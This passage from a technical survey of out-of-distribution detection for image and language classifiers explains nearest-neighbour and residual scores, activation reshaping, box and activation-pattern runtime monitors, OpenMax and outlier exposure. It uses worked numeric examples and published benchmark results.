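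The method assumes that novel inputs fall where known features are sparse, but makes no assumption about the shape of the known features. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour matches the best possible decision based on an estimate of the local density, provided that novel features are spread evenly over the region where known features are rare. If the features of a novel class lie among the known features, their nearest neighbours are close and the detector accepts them as known.

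Feature length affects the score here too. On a contrastively trained ResNet-50, leaving out the normalisation raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Known inputs tended to have longer features than novel ones, and distances between long vectors are large even when the vectors point in similar directions. After normalisation, every vector has length 1, and the squared distance between two vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, which depends only on their directions.

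With ordinary training on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour method had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, slightly better than the energy score's 58.4%, but the entire gain came from textures, where it scored 10.9% against 53.7%. The energy score did better on iNaturalist and on both sets of scenes, and its average AUROC was also higher (0.86 against 0.84). The nearest-neighbour method did clearly better only when Sun and colleagues changed the features through contrastive training, which lowered its average FPR95 to 38.5%.

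Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) had already used neighbours for novelty detection in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. They weight each of the k nearest training images by exp(−distance), and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the predicted class. If all the neighbours are dogs, a "dog" prediction scores 1, whether they are at a distance of 0.1 or 10. This weakness arises because dividing by the total removes the overall level of the weights, as softmax does with the logits. They found that the score worked best when training had explicitly arranged the features by distance, or had included images altered to mislead the network.

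Dropping an assumption can also reduce accuracy. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. The nearest-neighbour score probably does worse because it treats deviations in all directions alike, whereas Mahalanobis++ uses Σ⁻¹ to give more weight to directions in which known features hardly vary.

### Distance from the main directions

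Virtual-logit matching (ViM) assumes that the features of known inputs lie close to a flat space with far fewer dimensions than the feature vector. *In or Out?* (2023) states the other half of the assumption, that the features of novel inputs also have a component perpendicular to that space. In three dimensions, the features of known inputs would lie near a tabletop and those of novel inputs would lie above it.

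To find the tabletop, Wang and colleagues first shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants b in the linear layer disappear. They then take the D directions along which the training features are largest overall, with D = 1,000 for BiT and 512 for a ViT. The residual r(x) is what remains of an input's features after removing the part that lies along these directions. Its length ‖r(x)‖ is already a usable score, but it ignores the classes entirely, so ViM combines it with the logits. It multiplies ‖r(x)‖ by a constant α, adds the product to the list as a logit for an imaginary "novel" class, and applies softmax. With the sign turned so that higher means more familiar, the resulting ranking is the same as that of

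S(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − α‖r(x)‖

which is the energy score minus a penalty for leaving the main directions. The constant α is the average largest logit on training data divided by the average length of the residual, so that both parts have a similar scale. If those averages are 12 and 4, α is 3. Two inputs with the same energy score of 11 and residuals of 3 and 6 then score 2 and −7. The detector needs to store only the directions, the shifted origin and α.

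On BiT, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.91 over four novel datasets, compared with 0.78 for the energy score and 0.84 for the residual alone. Its advantage depended on how far the novel inputs' features lay outside the main directions. Textures had an average residual of 8.16, and ViM's AUROC on it was 0.99. Photographs from iNaturalist had an average residual of only 4.65, and two other detectors beat ViM on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling apart similar species requires information about individual classes, which the residual lacks.

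The gain was also smaller on a ViT, where the average AUROC rose from 0.95 to 0.96. Wang and colleagues attribute the high starting point to pretraining on more classes. The argument about lost directions is weaker for such networks, because g need not lose any information when a network has fewer features than classes. A single number computed from the logits still loses some.

A misleading residual can make ViM perform worse than the energy score alone. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the energy score had an FPR95 of 47.3% on the contrastively trained ResNet-50, while ViM's was 72.0%. Wang and colleagues, who proposed ViM, note that a method that involves no extra training is limited by the quality of the features it uses.

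### Reshaping activations before the energy score

ReAct, ASH and SCALE keep the energy score but alter the features that go into the linear layer. They build on the observation that novel inputs sometimes produce a few extremely large activations (the individual numbers in h(x)), which can push a logit as high as it would be for a familiar input.

- ReAct cuts every activation above a limit c down to c. The limit is the only thing it stores from known data, and its inventors recommended the 90th percentile of the activations there.
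- ASH works on one input at a time. In its common variant, ASH-S, it sets a fixed share of the activations, the smallest ones, to zero. It multiplies the rest by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all the activations before this step and Q_p the sum of those it keeps.
- SCALE uses the same factor but applies it to all the activations, without setting any to zero.

In a simple example, two inputs have four activations each, and each input's largest logit is the sum of its activations. The first input has evenly spread activations (3, 4, 6, 7), and the second has peaked activations (1, 2, 3, 14). ReAct's limit is 7, and ASH and SCALE treat the upper half of each input's activations as large.

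| Method | Logit, spread activations | Logit, peaked activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| ReAct | 20 | 13 |
| ASH | 61 | 55 |
| SCALE | 93 | 65 |

Without reshaping, the two inputs have the same score. ReAct removes half of the peaked input's large activation. In ASH and SCALE, the scaling factor is exp(20/13) = 4.66 for the spread input and exp(20/17) = 3.24 for the peaked one, so the spread input scores higher. All three methods improve detection only if the known inputs are the ones with spread activations, and they make it worse if the network produces peaked activations for known inputs.

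The effect of ReAct varies greatly between networks. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 0.71 to 0.83 on a ResNet-50d but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.49 on RepVGG, another convolutional network, even though they had moved the limit from the recommended 90th percentile to the 99th. Reshaping can also help other scores. When Sun and colleagues added ReAct to their nearest-neighbour detector, FPR95 on the contrastively trained ResNet-50 fell from 38.5% to 26.5%.

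ASH was much more fragile in Müller and Hein's comparison. Its FPR95 averaged 90.7% over the 44 networks, against 53.0% for the energy score without reshaping. One probable cause is that sums such as Q and Q_p make sense for activations that are never negative, like those after a ReLU, while the last features of many transformers take both signs. But that can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the training can reverse the result. ASH had an FPR95 of 80.3% on the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, but 40.6% on the contrastively trained one, the best result of any detector on that network. The plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of novel inputs on the same network.

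Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier observe that ReAct and ASH each apply one fixed rule to every class and architecture. An engineer can only partly check the assumption behind such a rule before deployment, because they can measure how peaked the activations are for known inputs but not for novel ones.

### Scores from earlier layers

Layers near the input respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later layers respond to whole objects, so a novel input might look odd at one depth and ordinary at another. Lee and colleagues found that, in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, distances computed at lower layers often separated novel images better than distances at the last layer. They calculated a Mahalanobis distance at every block of layers and combined the distances in a weighted sum. According to *Igeood* (2022), a layer's covariance matrix is often not invertible, so the method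 uses an approximate inverse, and a small classifier learns the weights from a mixture of known and novel examples. Learning the weights this way is one source of the dependence on tuning data described above.

Gram matrices capture which of a layer's channels are active together. A channel in a convolutional layer is a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Entry (i, j) of the Gram matrix is the product of channels i and j at each position, summed over all positions. If two channels have the values (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) at three positions, their entry is 1·0 + 0·3 + 2·1 = 2.

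For each class, the detector stores the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images, usually for several powers of the activations as well. For a new input, it adds up how far the entries fall outside the ranges of the predicted class. If the range for "cat" is 5 to 9, an entry of 2 contributes (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The score is the negative of the sum over all layers. This method resembles the box monitors of the next section, but it uses pairs of channels instead of single activations. It doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, but it does assume that familiar inputs stay within the extremes of the training data. One unusual training image can widen a range permanently, and a novel input whose channels combine in ordinary ways stays inside every range.

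Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, examined intermediate layers in a range of pretrained vision networks. They passed each layer's features through the network's own final stage and used the largest resulting probability as the score, which requires no stored training features. A single earlier layer rarely beat the last one, and any improvements were small and specific to one network.

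That result is narrow because the final stage was trained on the last features, so it may make poor use of information in an earlier layer. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting separate means and covariances at each layer. However, Wang and colleagues' result on BiT shows that using lower layers can still worsen detection on ImageNet.

Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the last, worked better for some networks. The gains were largest with three to six well-chosen layers. Most versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, gained consistently, while ViTs trained on class labels gained very little. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's features changing considerably from layer to layer while its predicted class stays fairly stable, so an earlier layer adds new information without contradicting the last.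 In the label-trained ViTs, early layers give nearly uniform probabilities, and confidence rises abruptly near the last layer.

To choose the layers without novel data, the method calculates the averaged score of each combination of layers for a set of unlabelled known images and sorts the scores into a histogram. It then picks the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning that the scores are most concentrated. For a CLIP network with ImageNet's class names as the known classes, this reduced average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on scenes from the SUN collection. The criterion doesn't guarantee good detection, because it uses only known images. A combination that gave every image the same score would have the lowest possible entropy but couldn't distinguish novel images from known ones.

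## Monitors built from activations seen in training

Tools that check programs for errors often replace the exact set of values a variable can take with a range that contains them all. Henzinger and colleagues applied this technique to neural networks. For each class, their monitor stores the range of every neuron's activations over the training images and rejects an input if any neuron's activation falls outside its range. Unlike the Gram-matrix detector, which also uses stored ranges, it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

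### Boxes around the training activations

An engineer builds the monitor after training the network, in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer, called the watched layer. Keep only the images that the network classifies correctly, and sort their activation vectors by class.
2. Divide the vectors of each class into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. The number of clusters grows until adding another one barely improves the fit.
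3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every neuron. Together these ranges form a box.

The network first predicts a class for a new input. The monitor then checks only the boxes of that class. It accepts the prediction if one of them contains the input's activation vector, and otherwise outputs "do not know". Clustering avoids putting a single box around two separate groups of vectors, which would also contain the empty space between them. A box for d neurons takes 2d numbers to store, however many training images it encloses.

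Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two neurons in its watched layer and two classes, here called A and B. The five training vectors of class A are (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), which gives the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. The box of class B is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. Suppose the network now assigns some new inputs to class A:

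- (0.03, 0.35) lies inside A's box, so the monitor accepts it.
- (0.041, 0.36) lies just outside, because 0.041 exceeds 0.04, so the monitor rejects it.
- (0.40, 0.48) lies in the middle of B's box, but the monitor rejects it too, because the network predicted A.

The near miss at (0.041, 0.36) may well be a false warning, and enlarging A's box would prevent it. The box is centred at (0.02, 0.33), with half-widths of 0.02 and 0.06. Increasing both half-widths by 10% gives [−0.002, 0.042] × [0.264, 0.396], which contains the vector. Enlarging the boxes has the same effect as lowering the threshold of a score.

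### What the monitor guarantees

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions. The monitor always accepts the network's prediction for an input used to build the monitor. Once the monitor's boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them, it also accepts every correct prediction. False warnings, in which the monitor rejects a correct prediction, can therefore occur only before convergence.

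Both propositions follow almost directly from the construction. But convergence concerns every input a known class could ever produce, so no finite set of images can establish it. The second proposition also does not establish why a prediction is wrong, since the rejected input may be a B that the network mistook for an A rather than a novel input. Neither proposition limits how many novel inputs the monitor misses. A box large enough to contain every possible vector has converged and satisfies both propositions, but it does not detect any novel inputs.

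*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) gives a narrower guarantee that does not depend on convergence. It extends the monitor so that an input does not trigger a warning if its values at a chosen layer are all within a fixed distance Δ of those of some training input. This covers slight sensor noise, for example, but not a valid new image that differs more than that from every training image.

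### On-off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed an earlier monitor that records only whether each neuron is active. It writes a positive ReLU output as 1 and a zero output as 0. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns produced by correctly classified training images, and it warns when a new input's pattern is not in the stored set. To make the monitor less strict, an engineer can also allow patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ positions. For example, if 001 is stored and γ = 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

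On-off patterns discard the size of the activations. In the two-neuron example, two of the five class A vectors have the pattern 11, as does every class B vector. A pattern monitor would therefore accept both (0.40, 0.48) and (400, 480) as an A. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring* generalises both kinds of monitor by using several bits per neuron to record which interval the neuron's value falls in.

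Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in binary decision diagrams, which represent sets of bit strings compactly but in practice handle only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they proposed watching only the neurons that most influence the predicted class. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes later versions that avoid the diagrams and count the positions where two patterns differ.

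The original tests measured how well the warnings matched errors on known classes, and included no novel classes. On MNIST, the network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With exact matching, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6%, of which 31.7% were misclassified. The warnings became more reliable, but the share of all errors they caught fell from about 69% to 16%.

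When the monitor reports a pattern as unseen, that pattern is absent from the stored set. Cheng and colleagues call this a "sure guarantee" and argue that it would make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. The guarantee does not cover whether the network has misclassified the input. With exact matching on MNIST, nearly nine in ten warnings were for digits that the network had classified correctly.

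### Tests with held-out classes

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on novel classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). For each dataset, they trained networks on the first k classes, for different values of k, and ran the monitored networks on test images from all the classes.

Their comparison included softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, which they adjusted for the number of classes. These thresholds did poorly when there were few known classes. On Fashion-MNIST with three known classes, for example, novel images mostly got a probability close to zero for at least one class, just as known images did. A softmax threshold is a box monitor on the output layer, with the range [α, 1] for the predicted class and no limits on the others. This may explain why combining the two brought no clear improvement.

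The box monitor generally detected more novel images than the softmax thresholds did, but it also raised false warnings. To imitate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues added the known-class test images to the monitor's training data. The first proposition guarantees that this removes the false warnings, so their removal is not evidence for the method. More usefully, detection often barely changed, which means that boxes large enough to contain all the known-class test images still excluded most of the novel images that the original boxes had excluded. In a separate MNIST test with five known and five novel classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate false warnings.

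The reported detection figures combine novelty detection with the detection of ordinary errors, because these experiments count any wrong prediction that the monitor rejects as a "true positive", including a known image that the network misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the networks' test accuracy ranged from 71% to 95%, depending on the number of known classes. With nine known classes and an accuracy of 71%, the test set would contain 2,610 misclassified known images and only 1,000 novel ones, so a monitor could get most of the possible true positives without rejecting any novel images. With two known classes, novel images far outnumber misclassified known ones, so those results are a better measure of novelty detection.

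The box monitor checked images much faster than the Boolean pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues. On MNIST, it checked 10,000 images in about 2 seconds while watching four layers, whereas the pattern monitor took 17 seconds while watching one. Building the boxes took 8 seconds plus 159 seconds for clustering, compared with 48 seconds for building the patterns. The pattern monitor ran out of memory (8 GB) on a layer of 84 neurons, so the comparison covers only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

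Henzinger and colleagues also tried shapes other than boxes. Balls were too coarse because a ball has the same radius in every direction, while neurons vary over different ranges. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, fit more tightly than boxes but took 121 seconds. Boxes in four layers detected more than octagons in one layer and gave fewer false warnings.

A monitor that watches several layers has separate boxes for each and accepts an input only if its activations fall inside the boxes at every layer. On MNIST, the warnings added by watching more of the last three hidden layers were mostly correct. With many known classes, the last layer alone was precise enough, but with few known classes, no single layer worked as well as the combination. This may be because a network can separate a few digits without its last layer representing as many of the features that would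 distinguish the other digits.

### Enough data and separate classes

The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which Henzinger and colleagues found too few for the boxes to stabilize. They therefore used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10% for this dataset.

A monitor that uses minimums and maximums can give many false warnings when training data is scarce. Suppose a class has m training images and a new image comes from the same distribution. For any one neuron, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with a probability of at most 2/(m + 1). With d neurons and one box, the probability of a false warning is at most 2d/(m + 1). This limit is 1.3% for 40 neurons and 6,000 images, as on MNIST, and 19% for 84 neurons and 900 traffic signs. The real rates are lower when the same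 images produce extremes in many neurons. Splitting a class into clusters makes false warnings more likely, because each box then encloses fewer images.

Henzinger and colleagues also assume that the layers near the output give similar activations for inputs of the same class and different activations for inputs of different classes. Training encourages this for the known classes, but the monitor works only if it also holds between known and novel classes. If the monitored layer gives dogs activations similar to those of trucks, as the logits did in Li and colleagues' experiment, more training data will not keep dogs out of the box for trucks. The monitor therefore depends on the data to make its boxes tight and on the classifier to give novel inputs activations that fall outside them.

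### Measuring distance and learning new classes

A yes or a no gives no indication of how unusual an input is. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced the box with a distance. For a cluster with centre c, whose box has a half-width of r_i in dimension i, the distance of a vector p is

d(p) = max_i |c_i − p_i| / r_i

and the monitor uses the smallest distance to any cluster of the predicted class. With the centre of A's box as c, the vector (0.10, 0.45) has |0.02 − 0.10|/0.02 = 4 in the first dimension and |0.33 − 0.45|/0.06 = 2 in the second, so its distance is 4. The box would have to be four times as wide to contain it. A threshold of 1 gives back the original box.

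That equivalence holds only if c is the middle of the box. Lukina and colleagues use the cluster's centre, which for k-means is the average of its vectors. The average for class A is (0.012, 0.318), and the training vector (0.04, 0.30) lies at a distance of 0.028/0.02 = 1.4 from it. At a threshold of 1, the monitor would reject this training input, so the first proposition no longer holds.

The distance is part of a larger system that learns new classes during use. When the monitor raises a warning, a person supplies the correct label, and the system adds the labelled input to its data. What happens next depends on the label:

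- If the network was right, the warning was false. Once too many warnings are false, the system recomputes the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class towards the distance of the rejected input. The more examples of the class it has collected, the smaller the step.
- If the network was wrong, the example may belong to a new class. Once the system has enough examples of that class, it replaces the network's final layers, retrains the network with an additional output, and builds clusters for the new class. It also retrains the network if its precision drops too far.

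Lukina and colleagues tested the system on five datasets, starting with about half the classes and limiting questions to 5% or 10% of the dataset's size. They measured precision, the share of warnings that were correct. On MNIST, precision was 81% for the distance, 60% for boxes and 71% for a softmax threshold. On CIFAR-10, it was 75%, 61% and 53%. On the traffic signs, where data is scarce, softmax had the highest precision at 75%, followed by boxes at 70% and the distance at 67%.

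Precision does not count missed novelties, and a monitor that rarely warns gives the system few examples to learn from. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the distance monitor had the highest precision, but the system learned only 42 of the 47 classes with it, compared with all 47 when it used boxes or softmax. Detecting new classes was easier than learning them well. The adapted network reached 97% accuracy on MNIST, close to the 99% of a network trained on all the classes from the start, but on CIFAR-10 it reached only 54%, while the fully trained network reached 79%. The procedure assumes that someone is available to answer immediately, which is unrealistic for a moving car.

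### Newer monitors

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result for boxes in *Monitizer*, a tool for tuning and comparing monitors. They used random search to tune the box monitor on MNIST to detect CIFAR-10 pictures while accepting at least 70% of the digits. The tuned monitor accepted 91% of the digits, but it rejected none of the CIFAR-10 pictures and only 1% each of Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters. Rejecting 9% of all inputs at random would have accepted as many digits and caught more of the novel inputs. When CIFAR-10 was the known dataset, the monitor ran out of memory.

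Taken at face value, these results mean that novel pictures fell inside the boxes more often than new digits did. They may also reflect a poor search, since the tuning was random and covered only some settings. Using the same tool with CIFAR-10 pictures as the novel inputs, Azeem and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.75 for the energy score but 0.25 for the maximum logit. These two scores are almost equal for a given input, so one of them probably had the wrong sign, which is a reason to treat the tool's other results with caution. The test does show that boxes that work on held-out digits may not work on other novel data, even when the inputs look very different.

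*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns the box monitor into a score for modern image networks, called BBAS. BBAS summarises each channel of a convolutional layer by its smallest value, largest value and the share of positions where it is active. It combines these summaries with the last features and counts how many values fall outside the nearest box. The vector (0.10, 0.45) would get a count of 2 for class A. Another version adds up the distances to the box, here 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. In both versions, a higher score means the input is less familiar.

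BBAS can also account for uncertainty about the class by weighting each class's count by its probability. If the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and their counts are 10 and 30, the combined count is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 30 = 18. This helped most on ImageNet, where the network often splits its probability between similar classes. The table compares the AUROC of the combined count with that of the best other detector in the same tests. GEN is another score computed from the softmax probabilities.

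| Known classes and network | Far OOD: BBAS | Far OOD: best other | Near OOD: BBAS | Near OOD: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.945 | 0.935 (ViM) | 0.907 | 0.906 (nearest neighbour) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.887 | 0.829 (relative Mahalanobis) | 0.800 | 0.813 (GEN) |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 0.951 | 0.965 (SCALE) | 0.786 | 0.814 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 0.920 | 0.928 (ViM) | 0.823 | 0.801 (relative Mahalanobis) |
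| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | 0.930 | 0.932 (ViM) | 0.830 | 0.790 (GEN) |

With ImageNet's classes and the same novel data, BBAS trailed SCALE on near OOD inputs with a ResNet-50 but ranked first with both transformers. SCALE has no published results for the transformers, so BBAS may rank first there partly because SCALE is missing from the comparison.

Which layers worked best depended on the novel data. For the CIFAR-100 network, adding three convolutional layers to a monitor that had covered only the last features raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 on far OOD inputs, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.77 on near ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near novel images share edges, colours and small textures with the known ones, so early layers add noise and little information. The amount of training data also mattered. More clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images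 per class, but slightly worsened it for near OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, which has 500.

Boxes can also monitor a language model, where the novelty lies in a question's topic rather than in a missing class label. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on medical questions using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They clustered the activations inside an added matrix, drew a box around each cluster, and widened each side in proportion to the cluster's standard deviation in that dimension.

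The boxes worked well only after Wu and colleagues added a fine-tuning loss that pulls the activations of a question and its paraphrase together. The table gives the share of questions each monitor rejected. The monitors should accept the paraphrased medical questions and reject the rest.

| Fine-tuning and monitor | Paraphrased medical | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
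| Ordinary, boxes | 9% | 22% | 34% | 39% | 55% | 54% |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 6% | 24% | 52% | 35% | 81% | 97% |
| With paraphrase loss, boxes | 3% | 55% | 58% | 91% | 95% | 84% |
| With paraphrase loss, Mahalanobis | 7% | 25% | 49% | 35% | 96% | 77% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the boxes did no better overall than the Mahalanobis distance, even though they rejected more of the medical paraphrases. The new loss allowed much tighter boxes, which rejected 91% of nutrition questions, up from 39%. It hardly changed the Mahalanobis distance's results on the three subjects closest to medicine, so the benefit came from matching the training to the monitor. The evidence is limited to one small model, a few random seeds and 100 questions per subject, but the gains on anatomy and nutrition are too large to be explained by which questions were sampled.

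## Training a classifier to reject

Most of the detectors described so far add a check to a trained classifier. An engineer can also build rejection into the classifier, either by giving it an output for "unknown" or by training it on examples that it should reject. But somebody has to choose those examples, and the novel inputs that arrive in use may look nothing like them.

### An "unknown" output

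Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax with an extra output for unknown classes. It needs only the known-class training data and works in four steps:

1. For each known class, take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their logits.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
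3. For a new input, measure the distance from its logits to the averages of its highest-scoring classes. The fitted distributions convert each distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
4. Lower each of these logits according to its outlier probability, add the amounts removed to a new logit for "unknown", and apply softmax to all K+1 logits.

Suppose the outlier probability at distance d is 1 − exp(−((d − 5)/2)²), and an input has the logits 10, 4 and 0. For simplicity, OpenMax revises only the top class here. At a distance of 6, the outlier probability is 0.22, so the top logit falls to 7.8 and "unknown" gets 2.2, but the top class still has a probability of 0.97. At a distance of 9, the outlier probability is 0.98, so the top logit falls to 0.2 and "unknown" gets 9.8, which gives "unknown" a probability above 0.99.

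The distance is informative because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish. Researchers can construct "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular but get a confident label. These usually raise one logit without the related ones, so they lie far from the class average. A photograph of an unknown species of shark may produce almost the same pattern of logits as a hammerhead, and Bendale and Boult concede that OpenMax may accept it. They also keep a threshold on the probabilities to catch inputs with weak logits.

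They also prove that OpenMax limits the open space risk defined by Scheirer and colleagues, provided open space is measured in logits rather than pixels. The remote inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem have very large logits, so their outlier probability approaches 1. The proof doesn't help when an image of a dog produces the logits of a truck. Since OpenMax doesn't retrain the network, it worsens results on known classes only by rejecting or relabelling images that lie unusually far from their class average.

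The other way to get an "unknown" output is to collect background images, label them all "other", and train the network on K+1 classes with the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues call this the most natural remedy for a classifier that can only choose among known classes, provided the background images are representative of the inputs it will receive. But they point out that in driving, the novel objects are different each time.

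### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the K classes and train the network to be undecided about outliers. For a known image x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) + w · H(x′), where H(x′) = −(1/K) · (log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the cross-entropy between uniform probabilities and the network's prediction for the outlier, and w sets its weight. With ten classes, a uniform prediction gives H = −log 0.1 = 2.30, the lowest value possible. A confident prediction, with 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, gives

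H = −(1/10) · (log 0.91 + 9 · log 0.01) = 4.15

Hendrycks and colleagues use a weight of 0.5 for images, so the confident prediction adds 2.08 to the loss and the uniform one adds 1.15. The slope of H with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, which is 0.81 for the winning class and −0.09 for each of the others. Training therefore lowers the winning logit and raises the other nine until all ten are equal.

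The method needs a large collection of outliers, but they don't have to be labeled. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains small pictures from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. For a network trained on Places365, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. For text, they used sentences from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the networks briefly on the new loss and then used the maximum softmax probability as the score.

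| Known classes | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews (text) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These are averages over several novel datasets, none of which the networks were trained on. The gains are much larger than those from changing the score alone, but they depend on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other novel images no better than before.

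### Softer labels for outliers

Uniform probabilities are a crude label for an outlier that resembles one known class more than the others, as a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replace the uniform label with a flattened copy of the network's own prediction. They divide the outlier's logits by a temperature T, apply softmax, and train the network to match the result. The network learns T during training, with a second loss term that favours values that make the flattened copy close to uniform.

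Suppose a network with the classes truck, cat and dog gives a school bus the logits 4, 0 and 0. The probability for "truck" is then 0.96. Ordinary outlier exposure pushes that probability towards 0.33, while the new method with T = 2 pushes it only towards 0.79. In practice, T settled between 1.5 and 2, then drifted down towards the end of training.

The case for softer labels has to rest on experiments, because Wan and colleagues' theorem does not prove that uniform labels limit the separation between known and novel inputs. They define separation as the average maximum probability on known inputs minus the average on novel inputs. A uniform prediction over K classes has a maximum probability of 1/K, the lowest possible, so a network that gave uniform predictions for every novel input would minimize the second average.

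They tested near and far novel images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. Learning T together with the network's weights lowered FPR95 by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points in five of the six comparisons with ordinary outlier exposure. In the sixth, CIFAR-100 against far novel images, FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 46.1%, which is the headline gain. Most of that gain came from images of house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7% but varied widely between training runs. Random soft labels, which carry no information about what an outlier resembles, were enough to lower the far average to 50.2%. With a Wide ResNet in place of the ResNet-18, the gain on far images was 1.3 points. Softer labels probably help a little, but the evidence that they help by preserving resemblances is weak.

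### The cost in accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight w so that the effect on known-class accuracy was negligible. The comparison by Wan and colleagues mostly confirms that the effect is negligible. OCL, the extra-class method in the table, adds refinements for datasets with rare classes. DOE transforms the outliers to make them harder.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
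|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 77.3% | 86.4% |
| Extra class (OCL) | 93.8% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.6% | 76.8% | 85.8% |
| Outlier exposure, softer labels | 94.8% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Outlier exposure, harder outliers (DOE) | 94.3% | 75.7% | 79.9% |

Outlier exposure lowers accuracy more under covariate shift, when images of the known classes look different from those in training, than on ordinary test images. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. They tested both on images from two other collections with the same classes, and on CIFAR-10 images with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions added. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these tests. They attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain over a very wide range of inputs, which evidently includes some unusual pictures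 of known classes.

They also describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary test images as significant, but Wan and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.4 points with the same architecture, known data and outliers. The result under covariate shift matters more for a deployed system, because a detector cannot restore a correct label that the network no longer gives.

### Synthetic outliers

If no suitable outliers exist, researchers can generate them. An early method trained an image generator to produce pictures near the boundary between known classes, then trained the classifier to have low confidence on those pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues found that real, diverse images worked better.

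VOS (virtual outlier synthesis, 2022) generates outliers as feature vectors rather than pictures. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, much as the Mahalanobis detector does, draws many points from it, and keeps the least likely ones. While the network trains, a small additional classifier learns to separate these points from known features. Its successor NPOS samples new points around training features whose nearest neighbours are far away, instead of fitting a Gaussian. Dream-OOD (2023) uses a text-guided image generator to turn low-density points into images that an engineer can look at.

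VOS and NPOS need no data beyond the known classes, but the outliers they generate can differ from known inputs only in ways that the features already represent.

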